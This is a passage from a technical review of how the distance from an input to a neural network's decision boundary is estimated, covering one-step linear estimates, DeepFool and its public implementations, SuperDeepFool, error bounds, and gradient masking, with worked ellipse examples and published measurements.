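The estimate is too large if the lead shrinks at an increasing rate ($\kappa > 0$) and too small if it shrinks at a decreasing rate ($\kappa < 0$). With $m = 1$ and $a = 1$, the estimate is 1, but the point reaches the boundary at 0.85 if $\kappa = 0.4$ and at 1.38 if $\kappa = -0.4$. If the lead starts at 0.5 instead, the estimate is 0.5 and the point reaches the boundary at 0.46 or 0.56, respectively. The error therefore falls steeply as the boundary gets closer.

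Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, derives bounds of this kind for the problem of telling rejected applicants what to change in order to be accepted. The recommended change is the one-step perturbation, which fails if it stops short of the boundary. In small networks trained without a special penalty, the step reached the boundary for every rejected test case in a German credit data set, for 74% in the criminal-justice data set COMPAS, and for only 0.3% in the census data set Adult. Across 80 small networks, the sign of $\kappa$ at the starting point matched the outcome for 94.7% of cases. In a deep network for face photographs, however, the share of points with $\kappa \geq 0$ and the share of successful steps differed by 35 percentage points, and Yueksel does not consider the rule established for deep networks.

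These results concern the distance to the boundary along one line. The nearest boundary point may lie in another direction, so the margin is at most this distance. An estimate that exceeds this distance therefore also overestimates the margin, but an estimate below it may be larger or smaller than the margin.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) separated the two errors. They trained a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers per image instead of the raw pixels, and located nearby boundary points by numerical optimisation. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the one-step estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. Farther out, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. The factor of 2 is surprising because the error should vanish as the distance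 shrinks, unless the gradient changes substantially even over such short distances.

The gradient's direction caused much less error. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it to the boundary, the distance was on average 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. They still warn against relying on it, because the angle between the gradient and the direction to the nearest boundary point grew with distance. For 7% of the images, the line along the gradient also left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

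*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a better result for ReLU networks with ten input dimensions. On 200 test points, the linear prediction was typically accurate even in a network with 938 parameters, and it improved as the networks grew to 6.4 million. But all these points lay between the boundaries of two classifiers, so they were probably close to the boundary, where the estimate should work best. Neither experiment shows how large the error is for a modern image classifier.

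The error also depends on which scores enter the formula. *FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) uses probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities level off as a classifier becomes confident, so the gradient is small at the input and grows towards the boundary, which makes the estimate too large. For two classes whose logits differ by $z$, the paper's formula relating the two estimates is equivalent to multiplying the logit-based estimate by $\sinh(z)/z$, where $\sinh(z) = (e^z - e^{-z})/2$. At $(5, 3)$ in the toy classifier, $z = 2$, and the probability-based estimate is 2.56, while the logit-based estimate equals the true distance of 1.41. At $z = 10$ the factor is about 1,100.

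To save computation, Sharma and colleagues then drop the gradient and use the logit difference as the distance. They argue that the two measures agree near the boundary, but this holds only if the gradient of the difference has length 1. Multiplying all logits by 10 would break the agreement without moving the boundary. In their experiments, the two measures still produced networks with similar accuracy, fairness and robustness.

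Yueksel proves more generally that multiplying the score by a positive constant is the only increasing rescaling that leaves the estimate unchanged at every point. Other rescalings that keep the boundary in place moved the success rate of the one-step recommendation from 0 to 100% on each of the three data sets. If the gradient is almost zero at the input, the estimate becomes very large no matter how far away the boundary is. Elsayed and colleagues guard against this in training by adding a tiny constant to the denominator and capping the loss.

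Running the network once more, at the predicted crossing, can correct much of the error in length. In the example with $\kappa = -0.4$, the predicted class still leads by 0.2 there. A parabola fitted to this lead, the initial lead and the initial slope reaches zero at 1.38, the correct distance along the line. Yueksel also searches the line directly, which takes 189 runs per point. Both methods keep the original direction, whereas DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the predicted crossing and takes another step from there.

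## How does DeepFool estimate the distance for a non-linear network?

DeepFool approximates the network with a linear classifier by linearising the logits at the current point. It moves to the nearest boundary of that classifier, then repeats the process from the new point until the network's predicted label changes. DeepFool estimates the input margin as the length of the total perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2015 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2016.

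When DeepFool's search succeeds, the perturbation it finds changes the label, so the length of that perturbation is an upper bound on the input margin. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the same is true of every minimum-norm attack, meaning any algorithm that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

### Two classes

With two classes, let $f$ be the difference between the logits, so that its sign gives the label. At the current point $x_i$, DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linearisation and takes the shortest step to where the linearised function is zero:

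$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.$$

This is the formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. If $f$ still has its original sign at $x_{i+1}$, DeepFool computes a new gradient there and takes another step. Once the sign changes, it adds up the steps to get the perturbation $\hat{r} = \sum_i r_i$.

Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$. It is negative inside an ellipse 4 wide and 2 high, positive outside, and zero on the ellipse itself, which is the decision boundary. The starting point $(1, 0.2)$ lies inside:

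- The value is $f = 1 + 0.16 - 4 = -2.84$.
- The gradient is $(2x_1, 8x_2) = (2, 1.6)$, and its length is 2.561.
- The step has length $2.84 / 2.561 = 1.109$ and leads to $(1.866, 0.893)$.

At the new point $f$ is 2.67, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops after one step. The linearisation had predicted 0. The point is well outside the ellipse, but DeepFool does not search for a shorter perturbation.

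For this function, the value after a step $r$ always exceeds the linear prediction by exactly $r_1^2 + 4r_2^2$. Every step aims for zero, so every step ends at a positive value. A search that starts inside the ellipse therefore always crosses the boundary at once, while a search that starts outside gets closer and closer without ever crossing. From $(3, 1)$, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Point before the step | Value of $f$ there | Length of the step |
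|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | (2.460, 0.280) | 2.365 | 0.438 |
| 3 | (2.062, 0.099) | 0.290 | 0.069 |
| 4 | (1.994, 0.086) | 0.0053 | 0.0013 |

After the fourth step, the point is less than a millionth of a unit from the ellipse but still outside it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the search often converges to a point on the boundary without crossing it. They therefore multiply the final perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments, to push the input across. Here this increases the length from 1.361 to 1.388. In the search from $(1, 0.2)$, the label had already changed, so the overshoot is unnecessary and raises the estimate by 2%, to 1.131.

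### Newton's method and the shortest path

For a function of one variable, DeepFool's step is $-f/f'$, which is the step in Newton's method for finding a root, a point where the function equals zero. With more variables, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for a system with fewer equations than unknowns, also called the normal flow method, and they rely on earlier proofs that it converges.

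The values of $f$ in the table shrink quickly, as is typical of Newton's method. Near the boundary, each value is roughly proportional to the square of the one before, so 0.290 falls to 0.0053 and then to about 0.000002. The method can also be seen as gradient descent with a step size of $|f|/\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, which adapts at every step, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

Newton's method finds a root, but not necessarily the nearest one. From $(3, 1)$, the nearest point of the ellipse is $(1.906, 0.303)$, at a distance of 1.297. DeepFool converges to $(1.993, 0.085)$, at a distance of 1.361, which is 5% farther even before the overshoot. Its first step points steeply downwards, and later steps turn towards the left as the gradient turns. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the linearised boundary, regardless of how far the search has already moved from the original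 input.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore call the algorithm greedy and say that it may miss the smallest perturbation. The convergence proofs show that the search reaches the boundary if it starts close enough, but not that it finds the nearest boundary point. Near the centre of the ellipse, the gradient almost vanishes, so a search from $(0.01, 0)$ takes a first step of length 200. DeepFool accepts this step because it changes the label. The search then ends without correcting the step, since DeepFool recomputes the gradient only when a step is too short to change the label.

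### Many classes

With more than two classes, each step also has to choose which boundary to aim for. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label of the original input, which stays fixed during the search. The algorithm starts at $x_0 = x$ and proceeds as follows:

1. For every other class $k$, compute the gradient difference $w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x_i)$ and the logit difference $f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_i)$.
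2. Estimate the distance to a tie with each class as $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$, and let $l$ be the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Step onto the linearised boundary with that class by adding
$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l.$$
4. If the label at the new point is still $\hat{y}$, return to line 1.
5. Otherwise, add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

The logit difference $f'_k$ is negative as long as $\hat{y}$ has a higher logit than class $k$, and $w'_k$ points in the direction that increases this difference fastest. Lines 1 to 3 approximate the decision region around the input with a polyhedron and move to its nearest face. For a linear classifier, the result is exact apart from the overshoot.

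For a non-linear network, DeepFool builds a new polyhedron after every step, and the nearest face may belong to a different class than before. The search can therefore start towards one class and finish in another. The greedy choice of the nearest face can also make the perturbation too long in this way, because part of it points towards a class that is no longer the target. Any change of label ends the search, so the final label may not be the class that the last step aimed for.

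To measure $\ell_\infty$ distances, DeepFool uses the dual norm in lines 2 and 3:

$$l = \arg\min_{k \neq \hat{y}} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w'_l).$$

In the ellipse example, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient $(2, 1.6)$ is 3.6, so both coordinates rise by $2.84/3.6 = 0.789$. The new point, $(1.789, 0.989)$, is again outside the ellipse, so the search stops with an $\ell_\infty$ estimate of 0.789.

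### The cost of a step, and the shortcuts in public code

Each step takes about as much computation as a one-step estimate that considers every class. It requires one backward pass per class, including the predicted class, which is 10 passes for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. DeepFool usually needs few steps, so most of the computation is due to the number of classes.

Public implementations reduce this computation by ignoring most classes. The GitHub account CausalLearning hosts what appears to be the inventors' own MATLAB and Python code. By default, this code considers only the 10 classes with the highest logits at the original input. These are the predicted class and nine competitors, so the code avoids 99% of the backward passes on ImageNet. CleverHans, a library of adversarial attacks, also uses 10 classes by default, but reselects them at every step.

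The limit has no effect on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have only 10 classes. On ImageNet, it can make DeepFool miss the nearest boundary if a class has a low logit that rises very steeply, like the third class in the previous section's linear example. The result is still a valid upper bound because both programs check the label against all classes.

The implementations also differ in other ways that affect the distance:

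| | Published algorithm | CausalLearning, Python | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes considered | All | Top 10 at the original input | Top 10 at the current point |
| When the 2% overshoot applies | Once, at the end | Before every label check | Once, at the end |
| Pixel limits | None | None | Clips values to the range 0 to 1 |
| Maximum number of steps | None | 50 | 50 |

When the search approaches the boundary from a side where its steps never cross it, the estimated distance depends on when the program applies the overshoot. In the search from $(3, 1)$, applying the overshoot before every label check carries the point across after three steps, at a distance of about 1.363. Applying it only at the end gives 1.388, as before. Two DeepFool implementations with the same 2% overshoot can therefore differ by almost 2% on the same input.

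Both programs also add a tiny constant to each step so the updates don't shrink to zero. CausalLearning's instructions tell users to remove the final softmax layer, because the search can become numerically unstable if it works with probabilities.

A more serious problem is that a search can reach the maximum number of steps without changing the label. Both programs still return the accumulated perturbation, but its length is no longer an upper bound on the margin. The Python function from CausalLearning also returns the final label, so a user can detect these failures, but a script that only averages the lengths will include them.

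Implementations also differ in how they treat misclassified inputs. The published algorithm measures the distance from the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. The version in the ARES library, thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*, compares the prediction with the label supplied by the user and returns the input unchanged if they differ, which gives a distance of zero. If the network makes many errors, the average distance over a whole test set can therefore be much lower with ARES than with the published algorithm.

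### The original measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, all of which are now outdated. They used two networks for each of three image datasets. For MNIST, these were LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a fully connected network. For CIFAR-10, they were a larger LeNet and Network in Network (NIN), and for ImageNet, the pre-trained networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

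They compared DeepFool with two earlier methods. One was the search of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of optimisation problems that penalise long perturbations. The other was the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient of the training loss $J$ and changes every pixel value by the same amount:

$$\hat{r}(x) = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

The table shows the average perturbation length as a share of the image's length, with the time per image in brackets.

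| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
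| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool found the smallest perturbations on every network. The perturbations found by the search of Szegedy and colleagues were only 4% longer on NIN and 30% longer on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, but DeepFool was more than 30 times faster on all four networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps to change the label. They also describe their ImageNet results as the first quantitative evaluation of robustness on that dataset.

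The times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. Judging by the ImageNet times, the researchers seem to have limited the number of classes there too. DeepFool took four to six times as long as the fast gradient sign method on the networks with 10 classes, and about ten times as long on those with 1,000. Searching all 1,000 classes would require a hundred times as many gradients per step as searching 10, and would probably have taken far longer.

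The comparison with the fast gradient sign method makes DeepFool look better than it should. DeepFool searches for a separate distance for each image, whereas for the fast gradient sign method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a single $\epsilon$ for the whole data set, the smallest at which 90% of the images were misclassified. Many images would have changed their label at a smaller $\epsilon$, but the average uses the single $\epsilon$ for them anyway. It also uses that $\epsilon$ for the other 10%, even though the attack failed on them.

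The choice of norm also works against the fast gradient sign method. Changing every value by the same amount is efficient when the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the perturbation, but wasteful in the Euclidean norm, because it spends as much on unimportant pixels as on important ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, dividing by the largest pixel value instead of the image's length, the gap narrowed:

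| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

Part of this remaining gap also comes from the single $\epsilon$. But a single gradient step never updates its direction, and no choice of $\epsilon$ can fix that. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some data sets the fast gradient sign method could not change every label even with a very large $\epsilon$. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that the gradient can also become vanishingly small far from the decision boundary. This made the method much less effective for measuring the boundary around points that were not chosen to be near the training data.

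A poor estimate can also lead to wrong conclusions about whether a network has become more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN further on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Robustness measured with DeepFool fell after the first pass. Estimates from the fast gradient sign method did not show this drop and exaggerated the later effect of the training. DeepFool's own errors could also have changed during training, but its smaller perturbations are stronger evidence of where the boundary lies.

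The more accurate network did not always have the larger average margin. GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet but had a smaller normalised margin, and the same was true of NIN relative to the CIFAR-10 LeNet. On MNIST, the more accurate network had the larger margin. The ImageNet averages cover all validation images, including the more than 40% that CaffeNet misclassified, so many of the distances are measured from a wrong label.

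### DeepFool in recent work

Researchers still use DeepFool to measure distance. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study an image classifier with a filter placed in front of it. The filter was modelled on gap junctions, the electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. The study compared this model with four others on greyscale CIFAR-10 images: an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and two that simplified the images before classifying them, one by JPEG compression and the other by reducing the number of brightness levels.

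Yue and colleagues measured each model's "worst-case robustness" as the average length of DeepFool's perturbation over the test images. The model with the retinal filter had the second-largest average. DeepFool also needed more than ten times as many steps on this model as on the others, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had needed fewer than three on ordinary networks. Yue and colleagues suggest that the filter surrounds each image with a deep region, shaped like a well, that is hard for an attack to leave.

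A simpler explanation for the long perturbations is that DeepFool computed its directions without taking the filter into account. Yue and colleagues passed no gradient through the filter, but they used the filtered image to check whether the label had changed. DeepFool would therefore need many steps even if a short perturbation existed. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, other gradient-based attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient. The long perturbations are therefore weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away.

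They allowed up to 100 steps and used the perturbation's length at step 100 if the label still had not changed, so some of the averaged lengths may not be upper bounds on the distance. They also applied the 2% overshoot when checking the label but left it out of the reported length, so a reported distance can be slightly shorter than the perturbation that changed the label.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the same distance estimates to try to recover the correct label of an input already identified as adversarial. It runs DeepFool on the input to move it into the nearest other class. If the original attack used a small perturbation, the input lies just across the boundary from its original class, so crossing the nearest boundary may well restore the correct label. This method only needs DeepFool to rank the classes correctly by distance, so an error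 that lengthens all the distances equally does not change the result.

Paiton and colleagues used a different method for their recent measurements because DeepFool's update would not have kept their perturbations perpendicular to each other or within the pixel limits. They used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a combination of a loss term and the perturbation's length, with both conditions as constraints, and chose the weight on the length by binary search.

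## How accurate are DeepFool's distances?

A successful DeepFool search gives an upper bound on the input margin, because the shortest label-changing perturbation cannot be longer than the one it found. If two searches succeed on the same input, the smaller result is therefore closer to the true margin. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) applied this in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* by running many attacks on every image and keeping the smallest perturbation.

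Nobody knows the exact margins of a large network, so researchers test DeepFool by looking for shorter perturbations that also change the network's prediction. Even a shorter perturbation gives only an upper bound on the margin, so DeepFool's error is at least the difference between the two lengths.

### Two conditions for the smallest perturbation

The smallest perturbation ends on the decision boundary, since one that went past it could be shortened. If the boundary is smooth there, the perturbation is also perpendicular to it, because otherwise the end point could move slightly along the boundary and get closer to the input. When $f$ is the logit difference between two classes, its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the perturbation $r$ and the gradient $\nabla f(x + r)$ lie along the same line. This condition can fail at a sharp corner of the boundary, or where pixel limits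 exclude the nearest point.

A perturbation can meet both conditions without being the smallest. In the previous section's example, the boundary is the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 4$ and the input is $(1, 0.2)$. The perturbation from the input to $(1.480, -0.673)$, on the lower side of the ellipse, is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 0.996. Neighbouring boundary points are all farther from the input, but the nearest point on the whole boundary is $(1.229, 0.789)$, on the upper side, at a distance of 0.632.

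### Correcting the ellipse example

DeepFool's estimate for this input was 1.109, without the 2% overshoot. The perturbation ends at $(1.866, 0.893)$, well outside the ellipse, so it violates the first condition. A line search corrects this by repeatedly halving the segment between the input and the end point and keeping the half in which the label changes. Here it stops at $(1.544, 0.635)$, 0.697 from the input. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) reports that DeepFool's end point is usually not on the boundary and applies the same correction.

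The corrected perturbation still meets the ellipse at an angle of 20 degrees to the perpendicular. To turn it, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, add a projection. If DeepFool has moved the input $x_0$ to $\tilde{x}$, and $w = \nabla f(\tilde{x})$ is the gradient there, the new point is

$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

The projection keeps the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$ and discards the rest. In the example, the perturbation $(0.866, 0.693)$ becomes $(0.470, 0.900)$, which points more steeply upwards, like the shortest perturbation. It is still too long, so a second line search has to shorten it until it ends on the ellipse.

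| Perturbation | Length | Angle to the gradient at its end point |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.109 | 24° |
| DeepFool, then line search | 0.697 | 20° |
| DeepFool, then projection | 1.015 | 9° |
| DeepFool, projection, then line search | 0.635 | 5° |
| Shortest | 0.632 | 0° |

Most of the improvement comes from the line search, which removes 0.41 of the excess length. The projection removes a further 0.06. These proportions would be different for an input where DeepFool moves in a poor direction but stops close to the boundary.

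### The SuperDeepFool algorithm

*SuperDeepFool*, revised in December 2024, has three authors, including Moosavi-Dezfooli, one of DeepFool's inventors. Its algorithm runs DeepFool until the label changes, applies one projection, and checks the label again. If the projection restores the original label, DeepFool continues from the projected point. Otherwise the search ends, and a line search can shorten the resulting perturbation. With more than two classes, $w$ is the difference between the gradients of the new label's logit and the original label's logit.

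The researchers also alternated the two kinds of step in other proportions. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median distance of 0.15. One DeepFool step per projection gave 0.13, three gave 0.11, and a full DeepFool run before each projection gave 0.10. The number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step was worse than projecting once. They suggest that repeated projections can undo DeepFool's progress, since every projection shortens the perturbation.

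There is no proof that the whole procedure converges, and on the ellipse it can fail. From $(3, 1)$, outside the ellipse, DeepFool approaches the boundary without crossing it. The projected point then lies on the tangent at the boundary point DeepFool has reached. A tangent never enters an ellipse, so the label doesn't change and the search continues. It soon alternates between boundary points near $(1.70, 0.53)$ and $(2.00, 0.04)$, both about 1.38 from the input. The nearest boundary point is 1.297 away, and DeepFool's first run had already found one at 1.361. The search fails because the ellipse bends too sharply there for an input this distant. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that the boundaries of image classifiers have small average curvature near the data, and their search nearly always succeeded in practice.

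### Measurements on image classifiers

To test the first condition, the researchers scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on the network ResNet-18. Most images regained their original labels only after the researchers shrank the perturbations to about 90% of their full length. Even slight shrinking would have restored the labels if the perturbations had ended on the boundary, so a typical perturbation overshot the boundary along its own direction by about a tenth of its length.

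The second condition is that the perturbation is parallel to the gradient at its end point, which means that the cosine of the angle between them is 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on the small network LeNet, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WRN-28-10. SuperDeepFool's averages on the same networks were 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, and if the boundary were flat, a perturbation at that angle would be about seven times as long as necessary. DeepFool's distances are not that far off, so the gradient must change direction considerably near the boundary. SuperDeepFool's 0.72 still corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so it does not come close to meeting the condition on ResNet-18 either.

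The next table compares median distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The last column gives the smallest median among five other search methods.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) |
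| Robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) |

DeepFool's median distance was between 1.7 and 4.2 times the smallest median found. On the robust MNIST network, it failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images. SuperDeepFool computed at most about 80% more gradients than DeepFool and far fewer than the other methods.

These figures may make DeepFool look worse than it usually is. The same paper gives DeepFool's median distance on an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 as 0.26 in one comparison and 0.19 in another, without explaining the difference. DeepFool also did better in an earlier paper, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which compared it with an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner and with a search that uses no gradients. On MNIST, DeepFool's median distance was 40% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, but on three ImageNet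 networks it was the shortest of any method.

One of those networks was also a ResNet-50. Brendel and colleagues report squared distances divided by the number of pixel values. For images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, their figure for DeepFool corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, compared with 0.31 in *SuperDeepFool*. The two teams used different trained weights and different code, and either difference could account for much of the gap. *AttackBench* (2024) tested more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that programming problems kept many of them from finding better solutions. A reported DeepFool distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which implementation produced it.

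### Does DeepFool always reach the boundary?

*SuperDeepFool* also contains a proposition about when DeepFool converges for two classes. It assumes that the boundary passes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input, that the gradient has length at least $\zeta$ within that distance, and that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. According to the proposition, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if $\varepsilon < (\zeta/\beta)^2$.

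The condition cannot be right as printed. The ratio $\zeta/\beta$ is a length, so its square is not, and the condition can become true or false just by changing the unit in which pixels are measured. The function $\arctan(x/1000)$ is a counterexample. It is zero at $x = 0$, and for a start at $x = 2000$ one can take $\varepsilon = 2100$, for which $(\zeta/\beta)^2$ is about 7,500. The condition holds, but the steps jump back and forth across zero and get longer each time. (DeepFool itself would stop after the first jump, because the label has changed, and would report a distance of 5,536 instead of 2,000.)

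The proof in the appendix ends with a different condition, $\beta\varepsilon/\zeta^2 < 1$. This one depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on DeepFool's steps. But the inequality from which the proof starts does support a narrower result. If $s_n$ is the length of the $n$th step, then

$$s_{n+1} \leq \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2.$$

Once a step is shorter than $2\zeta/\beta$, the following steps shrink towards zero, as long as the search stays where the two assumptions about the gradient hold. This is the rapid convergence seen in the search from $(3, 1)$. The search is then guaranteed to converge to a point on the boundary, but, as the researchers note, the perturbation is not necessarily perpendicular to the boundary.

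### An error bound close to the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a distance estimate with a known maximum error. They compute the gradient once, at the input, and follow it in a straight line to the boundary. For two classes, DeepFool's first step follows the same line. Let $t$ be the distance along this line and $d$ the true distance. Their theorem states that for any factor $\rho$ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, there is a zone around the boundary in which

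$$d \leq t \leq \rho\, d.$$

Therefore, $t/\rho$ is a lower bound on the margin within the zone. In the ellipse example, $t$ is 0.697, which is 1.10 times the true distance.

The proof combines a limit on how far the gradient can point in the wrong direction with a limit on how much the boundary can bend:

1. Close enough to the boundary, the gradient at the input deviates by less than some angle $\alpha$ from the direction of the shortest path.
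2. Near the closest boundary point, the boundary stays within a flat slab that extends a distance $\beta d$ beyond the tangent plane, where $\beta$ is now a number between 0 and 1.
3. A line from the input is certain to have crossed the boundary once it has advanced by $(1 + \beta)d$ in the direction of the shortest path. At an angle $\alpha$, this takes a length of at most $(1+\beta)d/\cos\alpha$.
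4. Setting $\beta = \cos 2\alpha$ ensures that the line leaves the slab while still in the region where step 2 applies. The length then simplifies to $2\cos\alpha \cdot d$, so $\rho = 2\cos\alpha$.

The theorem requires a function $f$ that is infinitely differentiable, is positive everywhere outside some large ball, and has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not meet these assumptions. They argue that one can replace the network with a function that does, and that agrees with it on the data up to rounding. This argument is weak for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump. The zone's guaranteed width is proportional to the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative. Smoothing a jump over a very short distance creates a very large second derivative, so the guaranteed zone may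 be extremely narrow.

Nobody can compute this width for a typical network, so the team estimated it from data. They chose $\rho \approx 1.461$, the value that maximises their lower bound on the width, and looked for the closest test image at which $t$ exceeded $\rho d$. The estimated width was 0.59 for an MNIST network and 0.58 for traffic signs, but only 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Between 11% and 16% of the images in their distance comparison lay within the estimated zone around the boundary.

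They then attacked the images with perturbations shorter than $t/\rho$. No attack within the estimated zones succeeded on the MNIST or traffic-sign networks. A few succeeded on the other two networks, affecting one image per data set according to the main text but three and five according to a caption. The estimated zone therefore does not prove robustness. It also relies on distances that are upper bounds, and if the true distances are shorter, the zone is narrower.

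For those distances, the team ran a slow optimisation with up to 10,000 iterations for each of several settings, as well as DeepFool and another fast search, and kept the smallest result for every image. This provides an independent check of DeepFool's averages:

| Data set | DeepFool | Smallest found | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.526 | 1.172 | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.318 | 0.255 | 25% |
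| CIFAR-10 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 22% |
| Traffic signs | 1.516 | 1.204 | 26% |

These errors are much smaller than those reported in *SuperDeepFool*. The networks were small or medium-sized with ordinary training, and the averages include only correctly classified images fairly close to the boundary, where linearisation works best. DeepFool was more accurate than the straight-line estimate on every data set except MNIST, so recomputing the gradient usually helped, even though the resulting distances have no error bound.

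### Gradient masking

All these errors arise even when the gradients are informative. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead a search, making the boundary seem farther away than it is. A mild case occurs when DeepFool uses probabilities instead of logits, which makes the first step too long. In the toy classifier, this step changes the label, so DeepFool stops, but the direction is still correct and a line search would recover the true distance. A line search cannot correct the estimate if the gradient points in the wrong direction, and if the gradient is zero, DeepFool has no direction to follow.

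*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes how CLEVER, a method that samples gradients near an input to estimate a lower bound on its margin, fails on a staircase function. The function is flat between its steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though a large enough change in the input changes the output. The sampled gradients did not reflect the steps, so CLEVER's estimate was too large to be a lower bound. DeepFool divides by the gradient's length, so it can overestimate the margin for the same reason.

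Gradient masking was common among early defences against adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Some made the gradient incorrect or non-existent, some made it random, and some made it vanish or explode. Using attacks adapted to each case, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

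*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that a network's gradients are sound, including that gradient-based attacks outperform gradient-free ones and that more iterations make an attack more successful. But if a gradient-free attack outperforms DeepFool, the gradients are not necessarily unsound. In the comparison by Brendel and colleagues, the gradient-free search found shorter perturbations than DeepFool on an ordinary MNIST network. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, found even shorter ones, so the gradients were usable and DeepFool used them poorly.

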